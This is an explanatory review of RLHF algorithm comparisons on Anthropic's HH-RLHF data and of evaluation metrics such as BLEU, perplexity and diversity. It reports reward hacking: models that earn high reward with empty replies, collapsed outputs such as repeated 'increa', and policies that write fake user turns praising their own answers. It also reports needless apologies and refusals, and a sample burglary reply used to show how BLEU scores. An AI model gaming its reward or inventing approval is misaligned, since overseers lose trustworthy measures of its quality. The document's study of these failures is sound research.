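PPO's answers in this study averaged 16.5 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. It is hard to say much of use about a recipe or a legal problem in so few words, so this PPO policy had probably learned to answer too briefly, which a different setup could avoid. One known difference in setup is how the two groups calculated advantages. Xu and colleagues used only the rewards that answers actually received, without the value model's later predictions. The "vanilla policy gradient" in the table is PPO without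 those predictions and without clipping, and on LLaMA it won 20 points more than PPO. It was still 15 points short of Xu and colleagues' PPO, so other differences must matter too.

Answer length also makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. Among the LLaMA models, win rate almost always rises with answer length, from PPO at 16.5 tokens to the two four-answer methods at just over 60. DPO's answers are much longer than those but win slightly less often. The win rates can't show whether longer answers are better when the alternative is a dozen words or whether GPT-4 just favours them.

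Changing the base model moved the scores much more than changing the method usually did. Switching from Pythia to LLaMA raised the score of RLOO with four answers by 20 points and that of DPO by 23. On both models, though, an RLOO version ranked first and PPO ranked last.

### A large search on small models

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared alignment algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, using HH-RLHF and a Reddit post summarization task. Each algorithm got the same computing budget for a search over three values of each of three settings, chosen after discussions with the algorithms' designers. A 2-billion-parameter reward model guided training, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged each trained policy against the SFT model on 200 prompts.

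| Method | Win rate over SFT, HH-RLHF | Win rate over SFT, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 68% | 75% |
| REINFORCE | 67% | 64% |
| RSO | 66% | 61% |
| PPO | 59% | 58% |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 58% | 68% |
| SLiC | 52% | 48% |
| IPO | 51% | 69% |

The paper's abstract lists IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n as consistently the top performers, but this is wrong for two of them on HH-RLHF. IPO was barely distinguishable from SFT and ranked thirteenth of the eighteen algorithms in the full table, and best-of-n fine-tuning scored a point below PPO. The claim seems to come from the summarization results, where IPO and best-of-n both did well.

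This study's version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, which makes it closer to Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO than to the original method. Its result in this table is therefore not a reliable guide for readers who would choose DPO because it can learn from a fixed dataset.

With 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

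so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. It is still more than 6 points for a win rate of 69%. The top five methods on HH-RLHF, which are within 3 points of each other, are therefore tied. The 10-point gap between DPO and PPO is just outside the margin for a difference between two such win rates (about 9 points, if we treat them as independent). DPO's 18-point lead over IPO is well outside it.

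Then there is the judge, whose accuracy Spangher and colleagues put at 70%. Suppose it made errors at random, reversing the correct verdict 30% of the time whatever the answers looked like. A method that truly won a share $w$ of the prompts would then have a measured win rate of

$$0.7w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.4w.$$

Even a method that truly won every time would score only 70% on average, yet GRPO scored 75% on summarization. With 200 prompts, a perfect method would reach 75% by chance about 7% of the time, so this result alone doesn't quite rule out random errors. But the formula also implies that the top five methods on HH-RLHF truly beat the SFT model on 90% to 98% of prompts, which is hard to believe of small models with the same starting point.

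So the errors are probably not random. The judge may systematically favour something that training on a related Gemma reward model encourages, which would inflate the win rates. Or the win rates may be fairly sound because the judge is more accurate on these pairs than on the ones behind the 70% figure, since a trained policy's answer can differ from the SFT model's more clearly than two answers in a dataset do. Either way, no simple correction for 70% accuracy would recover the true figures.

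A smaller, 2-billion-parameter judge ranked the same five methods highest, in the same order. It gave every algorithm a win rate on HH-RLHF 2 to 6 points lower than the larger judge did. The smaller judge was probably also the reward model that guided training. If so, the policies can't have gained mainly by exploiting its particular mistakes, because their advantage would then have shrunk under the larger judge. This comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that the two judges, both Gemma models, share.

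Spangher and colleagues also warn about mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt. In their most extreme example, the model summarizes a person's description of a troubled relationship by repeating the fragment "increa" until the output ends. Another summary is only the letter "A". Both examples come from the summarization task, and the researchers do not name the algorithms that produced them. They report that high rewards sometimes accompanied such behaviour, and advise readers to look at win rates as well as reward curves.

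### Fresh answers or fixed pairs

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training DPO on newly generated pairs instead of the dataset's pairs raised its score by 6.7 points, closing more than 60% of its gap to PPO. This suggests that some of the difference between algorithms comes from the answers they are trained on. Methods that keep sampling from the current policy are called *online*, and those that learn from a fixed dataset are called *offline*.

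It isn't obvious that online training should help in RLHF, because it adds no human judgments. The reward model that scores the new answers was trained on the same human comparisons that an offline method uses directly. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, such as a game, new attempts by contrast bring new information about the true score.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of the difference between them. Its four datasets included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled every pair and later evaluated the 770-million-parameter policies. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, while online training relied on a smaller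 preference model trained on the new labels.

Online training generally gave better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness. The offline method was tuned over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online method ran with one fixed configuration, so any advantage from unequal tuning would have gone to the offline method.

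Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gap:

- **Coverage.** Online training might win because it sees more varied answers. They saved every answer that the online run had generated, shuffled them, and trained offline on the result. Performance hardly improved on most of the datasets, including both of Anthropic's.
- **Quality.** The original answers might be too poor to learn from. They generated new pairs with the finished online policy, which was far better than the SFT model. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on SFT.
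- **Accuracy at ranking.** Offline policies might be worse at telling good answers from bad. In fact they ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below 50% and wrote better answers.

Training on answers similar to those the starting model writes did help. Slightly shuffling the online data did no harm, so the answers needn't come from the very latest policy. These results fit the idea that training works best on mistakes the policy is currently making. Training the policy to prefer one answer over another does little good if it would never write either.

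The result on quality seems to conflict with the PRO experiments, where ChatGPT's answers helped PRO, RRHF and SFT a great deal. The loss functions may explain the difference. Those three methods train the model to imitate the best answer, so a better one helps directly. A model trained with IPO may learn very little from two excellent answers that came from another policy.

This experiment used small policies and a model in place of people. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare more methods on larger models in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They started from Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned it on the chosen answers, and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to provide the training scores and preferences. GPT-4-Turbo judged 1,000 test answers against those of the starting model. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

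| Method | Training answers | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| SimPO | fixed | 86.5% | 68.3% |
| DPO | fresh | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| IPO | fresh | 88.2% | 84.9% |
| SLiC | fresh | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| PPO | fresh | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| RLOO | fresh | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| GRPO | fresh | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | fresh | 93.2% | 85.8% |

Using fresh answers raised DPO's win rate by 7.5 points on the helpful set and 5.6 on the harmless one. He and colleagues' claim that every online method beat the offline ones holds for the averages over helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, but not for helpfulness alone, where PPO scored below both offline methods. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, came close to GRPO on helpfulness but did worst of all on harmlessness.

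Online IPO and online DPO scored within about a point of each other on both sets, so IPO's 18-point deficit in Spangher and colleagues' study looks like a result of that study's setup rather than a general weakness of the method.

DAR is the paper's own method. It samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes on all of them, multiplying each answer's SFT loss by the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A/\beta},$$

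where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_t$ the current policy and $A$ the answer's advantage in standard deviations. The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have already become much more probable. The second favours high rewards, and the method caps the whole weight, with 20 working best. If $\beta$ is 0.05, as in one of the paper's experiments, and the first factor is close to 1, an answer just 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches the cap, while one 0.15 below gets a weight of 0.05. DAR then comes close to imitating every above-average answer equally and ignoring the rest, whereas RAFT imitates only the best one.

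DAR leads on helpfulness, but its 0.3-point lead over GRPO on harmlessness is no larger than the variation between runs. DAR also led PPO, RLOO and GRPO in a second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge. PPO again came last, with a 61.7% win rate on helpfulness compared with 84.5% for RLOO. PPO's results again depended heavily on its setup, as adding a second KL penalty for moving away from the current policy raised its win rate on the helpful set from 80.9% to 88.4%, with a Qwen model as judge.

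He and colleagues used the workers' preferences only to choose the answers for the initial SFT. For preference training, they kept the prompts but had an AI model decide which answers were better. The study is therefore good evidence about how the algorithms optimize a given signal, but weaker evidence about how well they learn from Anthropic's comparisons.

### What equal tuning does to the differences

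In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) show how much tuning can matter, although they did not use HH-RLHF. They gave eight offline methods the same SFT starting point and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the tuned methods had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%. ASFT, which originally had no $\beta$ setting, had the lowest. Adding and tuning $\beta$ had raised its win rate by 43.4 points, eight times the gap between the best and worst tuned methods.

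One difference that remained after tuning on harder data was between pairwise and pointwise losses. *Pairwise* losses, such as those of DPO, IPO and SimPO, depend on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. *Pointwise* losses push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the four pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise methods and 2.6% for SFT. The differences among the pairwise methods were about the size of the margin of error.

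Another of their results may help explain why RRHF did worse than DPO. ORPO is a pairwise method that, like RRHF, normally trains with an SFT term in its loss. Starting from an SFT model, it scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 without that term and 13.4% with it. If imitating the chosen answers limits RRHF in the same way, we would expect it to score close to SFT, as Xu and colleagues found. The explanation fits PRO less well, because its SFT term has a weight of only 0.05 on pairs.

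DPO's results also depend on whether SFT comes first. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained a very small model, OPT-350M, on HH-RLHF and counted how many answers a reward model scored above a fixed threshold.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

DPO alone scored below SFT on both helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO after SFT scored above SFT on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness, although according to the abstract the combination won on every metric. Each percentage comes from 50 prompts, giving a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of these gaps could be chance. DPO also trained for one pass through the data with LoRA, against two for SFT, and the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF. The study is best read as an illustration of how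 a paper could report DPO as better or worse than SFT on this dataset with the same DPO loss.

### Which differences explain the reversals

| Study | Base model | Source of training answers | Tuning | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | dataset pairs; own answers for PPO | PPO settings from a library example | held-out reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | dataset pairs for DPO; own answers for PPO and iterative DPO | detailed for PPO and DPO only | held-out reward model; GPT-4 on 100 prompts |
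| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA-7B | dataset pairs for DPO; own answers for the rest | limited search, in Spangher and colleagues' view | GPT-4 against chosen answers, 1,000 prompts |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | newly collected pairs for DPO; own answers for PPO and REINFORCE | equal search for every method | 7B Gemma judge against SFT, 200 prompts |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | fixed pairs for offline methods; own answers for online ones | best of several checkpoints | GPT-4-Turbo against SFT, 1,000 prompts |
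| Pant | OPT-350M | dataset pairs | shorter training for DPO than for SFT | reward model trained partly on this data, 50 prompts per set |

Differences in implementation best explain why PPO's rank varies so much between studies. PPO has more parts than the other methods, and the KL weight, the use of the value model's predictions, and the choice of what the penalty measures distance from all have a large effect. Its rank varies from first to last even between studies in which DPO does about equally well. A low score for PPO on this data is therefore evidence about one PPO setup. The high scores in Xu and colleagues' study show how well PPO can do, but also that getting such scores may take work.

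For DPO, the source of the answers matters most. The two studies that trained it on both fixed and fresh pairs found that fresh answers improved results, and Tang and colleagues found the same for IPO in a more tightly controlled comparison. Much of the apparent difference between DPO and reinforcement learning on this dataset comes from whether the answers are fixed or fresh. With fresh answers, DPO performs about as well as RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE.

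The fall of RRHF and PRO is harder to explain. A change of metric is unlikely to be the cause, because the paper that introduced PRO and the one that found no benefit from it apparently used the same reward model. The stronger SFT baseline alone accounts for RRHF's change of position. But PRO's own score fell despite a newer base model, which suggests that its training setup was responsible. Running PRO on Llama 2 with its designers' settings, and scoring it alongside Xu and colleagues' DPO and PPO models, would show how much of the fall came from tuning.

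## What word overlap, perplexity and diversity measure

Papers that rank methods by reward often report other automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and diversity scores count distinct words and phrases. None of them depends on the reward model, so they could reveal when a policy has raised its reward by writing worse text. But each misses some flaws, and two papers can use the same name for different quantities.

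### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

Researchers at IBM developed BLEU for machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the calculation. It uses *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

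$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}_{\text{answer}}(g),\, \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g))}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{answer}}(g)}.$$

The minimum "clips" the count, so repeating a word does not help. If the reference contains "house" once, the answer "house house house house" gets one match out of four. BLEU then multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min(1,\, e^{1 - r/c})\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4},$$

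where $c$ is the answer's length in words and $r$ the reference's. Without the penalty, a very short answer could get a perfect score from a few safe words.

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. As Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines it, the score depends on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If that series has $L$ words, recall is $L/r$ and precision is $L/c$. Giving them equal weight produces

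$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{r + c}.$$

Suppose a person asks for help with a burglary, and the reference is the refusal "I can't help you break into your neighbour's house."

| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry, that would be burglary, so I won't explain it. | 0 | 0.11 |
| I can't help you. | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| I can help you break into your neighbour's house. Try the back window first. | 0.45 | 0.70 |
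| I can help you break into your neighbour's house. | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The first answer is a good refusal, but the only word it shares with the reference is "I". The brevity penalty removes most of the second answer's BLEU score. Both harmful answers outscore both refusals. The last answer differs from the reference by one word. Its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and its BLEU score is the fourth root of their product, 0.75.

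In a similar example from Lin, "the gunman kill police" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", despite having the opposite meaning.

### BLEU against reward in the PRO experiments

Song and colleagues used BLEU to measure text quality, alongside their held-out reward model. They compared each method's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset and reported BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. The table below ranks the six methods they trained on the unmodified data.

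| Method | BLEU | Reward | BLEU rank | Reward rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Hindsight | 24.06 | 45.00 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SFT | 21.80 | 48.83 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| RLHF (PPO) | 21.19 | 48.93 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 48, so Spearman's rank correlation is

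$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 48}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx -0.37.$$

Two unrelated rankings of six methods would give a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time, and removing Chain of Hindsight changes the correlation to +0.10. The table therefore offers no evidence that BLEU and reward agree, and too little to establish that they conflict.

Chain of Hindsight has the highest BLEU and the lowest reward. Its BLEU is higher than ChatGPT's (24.06 to 22.56), although ChatGPT's reward is 23 points higher. One plausible explanation is that the model trains on both answers in each pair and picks up the dataset's wording from them, which raises BLEU whether or not it learns to write the preferred kind of answer.

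BLEU ranks models better when their quality differs widely. Song and colleagues also tested five models (LLaMA, OpenAI's Curie, Alpaca, the chatbot ChatGLM and ChatGPT) without training them on HH-RLHF. BLEU and reward put these five in the same order, with BLEU rising from 13.1 to 22.6. The six trained methods are within 3.2 BLEU points of each other, and all of them learned directly from the dataset's answers. Differences in how closely they imitate its wording could easily affect their BLEU scores more than differences in quality do.

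Every model has its lowest BLEU on the harmless subset, as we would expect if there are many good ways to refuse a request. On that subset, PRO has the lowest BLEU of the six trained methods and by far the highest reward.

### What happened when PRO lost its SFT term

Song and colleagues tested the SFT term in PRO's loss by removing it. In another run they removed the reward-gap temperatures as well.

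| Training | Harmless BLEU | Harmless reward | Helpful-base BLEU | Helpful-base reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA) | 10.82 | 51.16 | 12.78 | 31.71 |
| SFT | 15.07 | 55.96 | 20.40 | 41.36 |
| PRO | 12.05 | 62.96 | 20.83 | 48.51 |
| PRO without SFT term | 6.94 | 67.20 | 10.37 | 46.60 |
| PRO without SFT term or temperatures | 0.88 | 52.81 | 6.74 | 42.97 |

Removing the SFT term raised the reward on the harmless subset by 4.2 points, while BLEU fell by more than 40%. Perhaps the model became better at refusing, and BLEU fell because its refusals no longer used the reference's words. The SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, and BLEU measures similarity to them, so removing the term would probably lower BLEU even if the text were just as good. Shorter refusals could also lower BLEU. The brevity penalty alone reduces the score by about 43% when an answer is 64% as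 long as its reference.

Alternatively, the model's text may have gotten worse in a way that doesn't lower its reward on attack prompts. The same model's reward fell on all three helpful subsets, including by 9.7 points on helpful-online, and its overall reward dropped from 55.35 to 53.25. This would fit a model that answers everything briefly or evasively, which is safe when the prompt is an attack but doesn't help someone with a real question.

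The version Song and colleagues trained on the data with Alpaca's answers added supports this too. When trained without the SFT term or the temperatures, it had a BLEU of 0.52 on the harmless subset and 2.13 on helpful-base, far below untrained LLaMA. Its helpful-base reward was 23.41, also below LLaMA's, so the model was almost certainly broken. Yet its harmless reward was 55.90, nearly the same as the SFT model's in the table. A nonsensical reply to a request for help with a crime is harmless, so a high harmless reward does not rule out serious damage to the text.

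The evidence therefore suggests that some of the damage was real, but it cannot show how much of the 4.2-point gain was also real. Reading a sample of the answers would give better evidence than either score.

Removing only the SFT term from the version with Alpaca's answers raised overall reward from 58.72 to 59.71 and lowered BLEU from 22.11 to 18.29. A developer who looked only at reward would have dropped the term. In contrast, when Song and colleagues added the policy's own answers to the original pairs, BLEU rose from 21.54 to 23.77 and reward fell slightly.

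### Two quantities called perplexity

The perplexity of an answer $y$ under a language model $q$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one quarter. Perplexity depends on which text we score and which model we use, and the RRHF and RAFT papers differ on both.

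| | RRHF paper | RAFT paper |
|---|---|---|
| Text | answers the policy wrote | chosen answers from held-out data |
| Scoring model | GPT-2 medium | the policy itself |
| LLaMA-7B, unmodified | 20.78 | 4.781 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | not reported | 3.781 |
| Best result for the paper's method | 14.41 | 3.921 |

Unmodified LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 20.78 in one paper and 4.781 in the other, so comparing RRHF's perplexity with RAFT's would be meaningless.

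Yuan and colleagues measured the perplexity of the policy's answers under GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. High perplexity means that GPT-2 assigns the text low probability, which can be a sign that the text is garbled. When they trained LLaMA with RRHF, its reward rose but its perplexity more than tripled, to 67.12. They suggest this happened because LLaMA had not first been trained to follow instructions. Perplexity hardly changed when they started from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had been.

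Bland or repetitive text is easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't prove quality. A few extreme values can also distort the average. The dataset's chosen answers have a perplexity of 21.46 and the rejected ones 121.29, a surprisingly large gap between answers from the same family of models. If Yuan and colleagues averaged the perplexities of individual answers, a few outliers could explain the gap, since 99 answers at 20 and one at 10,000 average about 120.

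Dong and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the trained policy still predicts the chosen answers. SFT trains for this, so the SFT model's perplexity is low, at 3.781. Later training raised it to 4.031 with RAFT and 4.156 with PPO. The geometric mean probability per token of the chosen answers is 24.8% for the RAFT model and 24.1% for the PPO model. It is 22.4% for the PPO model with the lighter KL penalty, which had a slightly higher reward.

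Dong and colleagues call this perplexity "fluency", but they calculate it on the dataset's chosen answers rather than the policy's own. A policy could write poor answers and still predict the chosen ones well, and one that had learned to write better answers than the dataset's might predict them worse. The measure is closer to a check on how much the policy has retained from SFT. RAFT had a better combination of reward and perplexity than PPO once the reward passed 1.85, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not outperform PPO when the model changes less.

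### Counting different words

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. It falls as the text gets longer, because common words recur. If 100 words contain 60 different ones and the next 100 add 30 new ones, distinct-1 drops from 0.60 to 0.45. *MSTTR-100*, the mean segmental type-token ratio, avoids this by cutting the text into segments of 100 words and averaging the share of different words in each. In these results, *unique-n* appears to count the n-grams that occur exactly once.

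| Answers | Reward | MSTTR-100 | Distinct-1 | Unique-1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers | 1.873 | 0.624 | 0.036 | 10,702 | 154.2 |
| SFT | 0.772 | 0.597 | 0.031 | 8,198 | 145.4 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 0.597 | 0.033 | 7,370 | 127.8 |
| RAFT, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 0.611 | 0.032 | 8,691 | 156.2 |
| RAFT, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 0.589 | 0.031 | 8,122 | 150.0 |

PPO looks slightly more diverse than RAFT by distinct-1 and less diverse by unique-1. Length explains much of this, since PPO's shorter answers repeat common words less but also have fewer chances to use rare ones. By MSTTR-100, which is a fairer comparison, RAFT is more diverse than PPO at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but less diverse at 0.85, the setting with the highest reward. PPO ran only with default sampling settings, so the results do not show that either algorithm is more diverse in general.

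The differences in diversity may also be larger than they look. Dong and colleagues report a limit of 128 new tokens per answer but average lengths of up to 161, so the counts may include the prompts. Because the prompts are the same for every model, including them would make the diversity scores more similar.

Even an accurate diversity score doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so randomly chosen words would score near the top. Diversity scores are most useful as a warning when they fall sharply during training.

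In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) designed a measure to detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards with poor answers. They paired the model's own answers to prompts from the same dataset and measured how similar the answers were. They drew the prompts equally from five datasets, three of them Anthropic's. Their training method resembles RAFT, with a penalty in the loss for moving away from the starting model.

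METEOR, a translation metric, is used here to measure diversity by comparing answers to different questions. It matches words between two texts, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, and combines precision and recall. A high score is normally desirable because it means a translation is close to its reference, but here it is a bad sign, since answers to different questions should differ.

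Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to each other. With a penalty weight of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity between answers stayed almost the same as for unmodified LLaMA. The models' typical failures included unnecessary apologies and refusals, false claims to work in a large technology company's support team, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of answers.

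The rewards in this comparison came from a held-out reward model, trained on different prompts from the reward model that guided the policy. The held-out model still scored the collapsed policy highest, so METEOR similarity revealed a failure that the rewards did not. METEOR similarity would not reveal a policy that exploits the reward model differently on each prompt. High similarity could also be mistaken for collapse on attack prompts, where a good policy may refuse many requests in similar words.

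### When word overlap tracks human judgment

BLEU's reputation comes from strong results in translation. Papineni and colleagues asked 20 people to rate Chinese-to-English translations by three machine systems and two humans. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for bilingual ones. These correlations use each system's average score, and five systems ranging from poor software to professional translators are fairly easy to rank. Translation also limits the possible answers, because the source text fixes the meaning.

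In dialogue, reasonable replies to the same message can differ widely in meaning and wording. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one person suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and suggests doing something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's would get a BLEU score of zero.

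Twenty-five volunteers rated replies from 1 to 5, and the study kept the 23 whose ratings agreed reasonably well with the others'. There were 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical discussions of the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies, including one by a person and one drawn at random from elsewhere. The table shows rank correlations with the average human rating.

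| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with n-grams up to 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU with n-grams up to 4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations for the automatic metrics is statistically significant. The Twitter correlation for standard BLEU is less reliable than it looks, because only four replies scored above a billionth and the correlation came from the small constant that the software adds to avoid exact zeros. BLEU also fell sharply when a reply's length differed from the reference's by more than about six words, although people rated such replies almost as highly as others.

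The replies came from people and from models of the mid-2010s, and ranged from random to human-written. A wide range of quality normally makes a correlation easier to find, so BLEU could do even worse on the smaller differences between alignment methods. However, these correlations are for single replies, while HH-RLHF papers average over hundreds or thousands of answers. Averaging removes random errors, but not a consistent advantage for methods that imitate the reference's wording.

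Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by changing the references. They took 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had several language models write reference answers. They counted how often users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
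|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU came within about three points of strong reward models when it had five references, but did worse than always choosing the longer answer when it had only one from a very weak model. Even strong models' references varied in usefulness. Single references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave over 72%, but Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers, which apparently made BLEU less informative.

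In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000, in both English and Ukrainian. The better answer matches the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and its labels for the two languages, so word overlap happens to reward a correct fact and format.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO training, in place of a reward model. The figures below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

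| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced most of the gain from training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and about 60% of it on the smaller one. On Llama, training with BLEU scored slightly above training with the reward model but below SFT. Random rewards hardly helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU provided a real training signal.

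Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which model wrote which answer. Counting ties, one judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-trained model in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-trained model in the remaining 47.5%. This is reasonable evidence that the two models are similar in quality, but too little to establish that they are equal.

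The contrast with Liu and colleagues makes sense because a detailed instruction narrows the range of good answers, and a strong model's reference is likely to contain the facts and format a good answer needs. Chang and colleagues trained mostly on writing tasks because BLEU agreed well with preferences on those tasks. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

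BLEU is less suited to HH-RLHF, where each prompt normally has one reference, written by a 2022 model, that may be worse than the answers scored against it. In the RRHF paper, people preferred the trained model's answer in 59 of 100 comparisons with the dataset's chosen response, which serves as the reference, and preferred the chosen response in 11. Once a policy is better than its references, further improvement can lower its BLEU score.

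Stronger references might solve that problem for the helpful prompts. The *BLEUBERI* results offer little guidance on the attacks, because Chang and colleagues left out prompts that any reference model refused to answer. References for the attacks would have to cover many ways of refusing, and a harmful answer could still match most of their words.

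## When the reward score rises and the answers get worse

The model with the highest reward in the RRHF paper writes friendly replies that have almost no content. This is an extreme case of *over-optimization*, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. Researchers cannot detect over-optimization from the score alone, so their experiments on it need a second measure of quality, such as another reward model or human judgment.

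### A high score for empty replies

Yuan and colleagues usually sampled the policy's answers before training began. In one experiment they sampled during training instead, switching to the latest version of the policy every 32 steps. The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −1.03 for the standard method. If that lead of 1.37 were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer the new answers 80% of the time. The 1.37 lead is nearly six times the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers.

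One reply gives thanks for the help, adds "You're welcome!" and offers more help, without mentioning any topic.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86 and the perplexity of the answers from 64 to 20. The reward was still higher than that of PPO (−1.03) or three rounds of ordinary RRHF (−0.94). Yuan and colleagues call the result satisfactory, but they preferred to omit the penalty because it requires a reference model and another setting to tune. Ranking the models by reward would place the useless model 1.2 points above the one with the penalty.

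Models trained with online sampling also tended to continue the conversation on their own. A model would ask whether its response was harmless and helpful, then write a user's turn confirming that it was. The reward model scores the whole text, so this invented praise can raise the score. Yuan and colleagues therefore cut off each test answer at the first label marking a new turn.

The score after that cut was 0.34. The cut may have missed the empty reply quoted above because that reply reads like two people thanking each other within a single turn, with no label between them.

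### Two reward models from two halves of the data

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimization by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one model and used the other only to score the results. They repeated this for seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The training and test reward models gave closely matching scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training model's score was higher because the policy had begun to exploit errors that this model had learned from its half of the data and the test model had not. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones. Answers in this test were limited to 32 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how soon the scores would diverge with longer answers.

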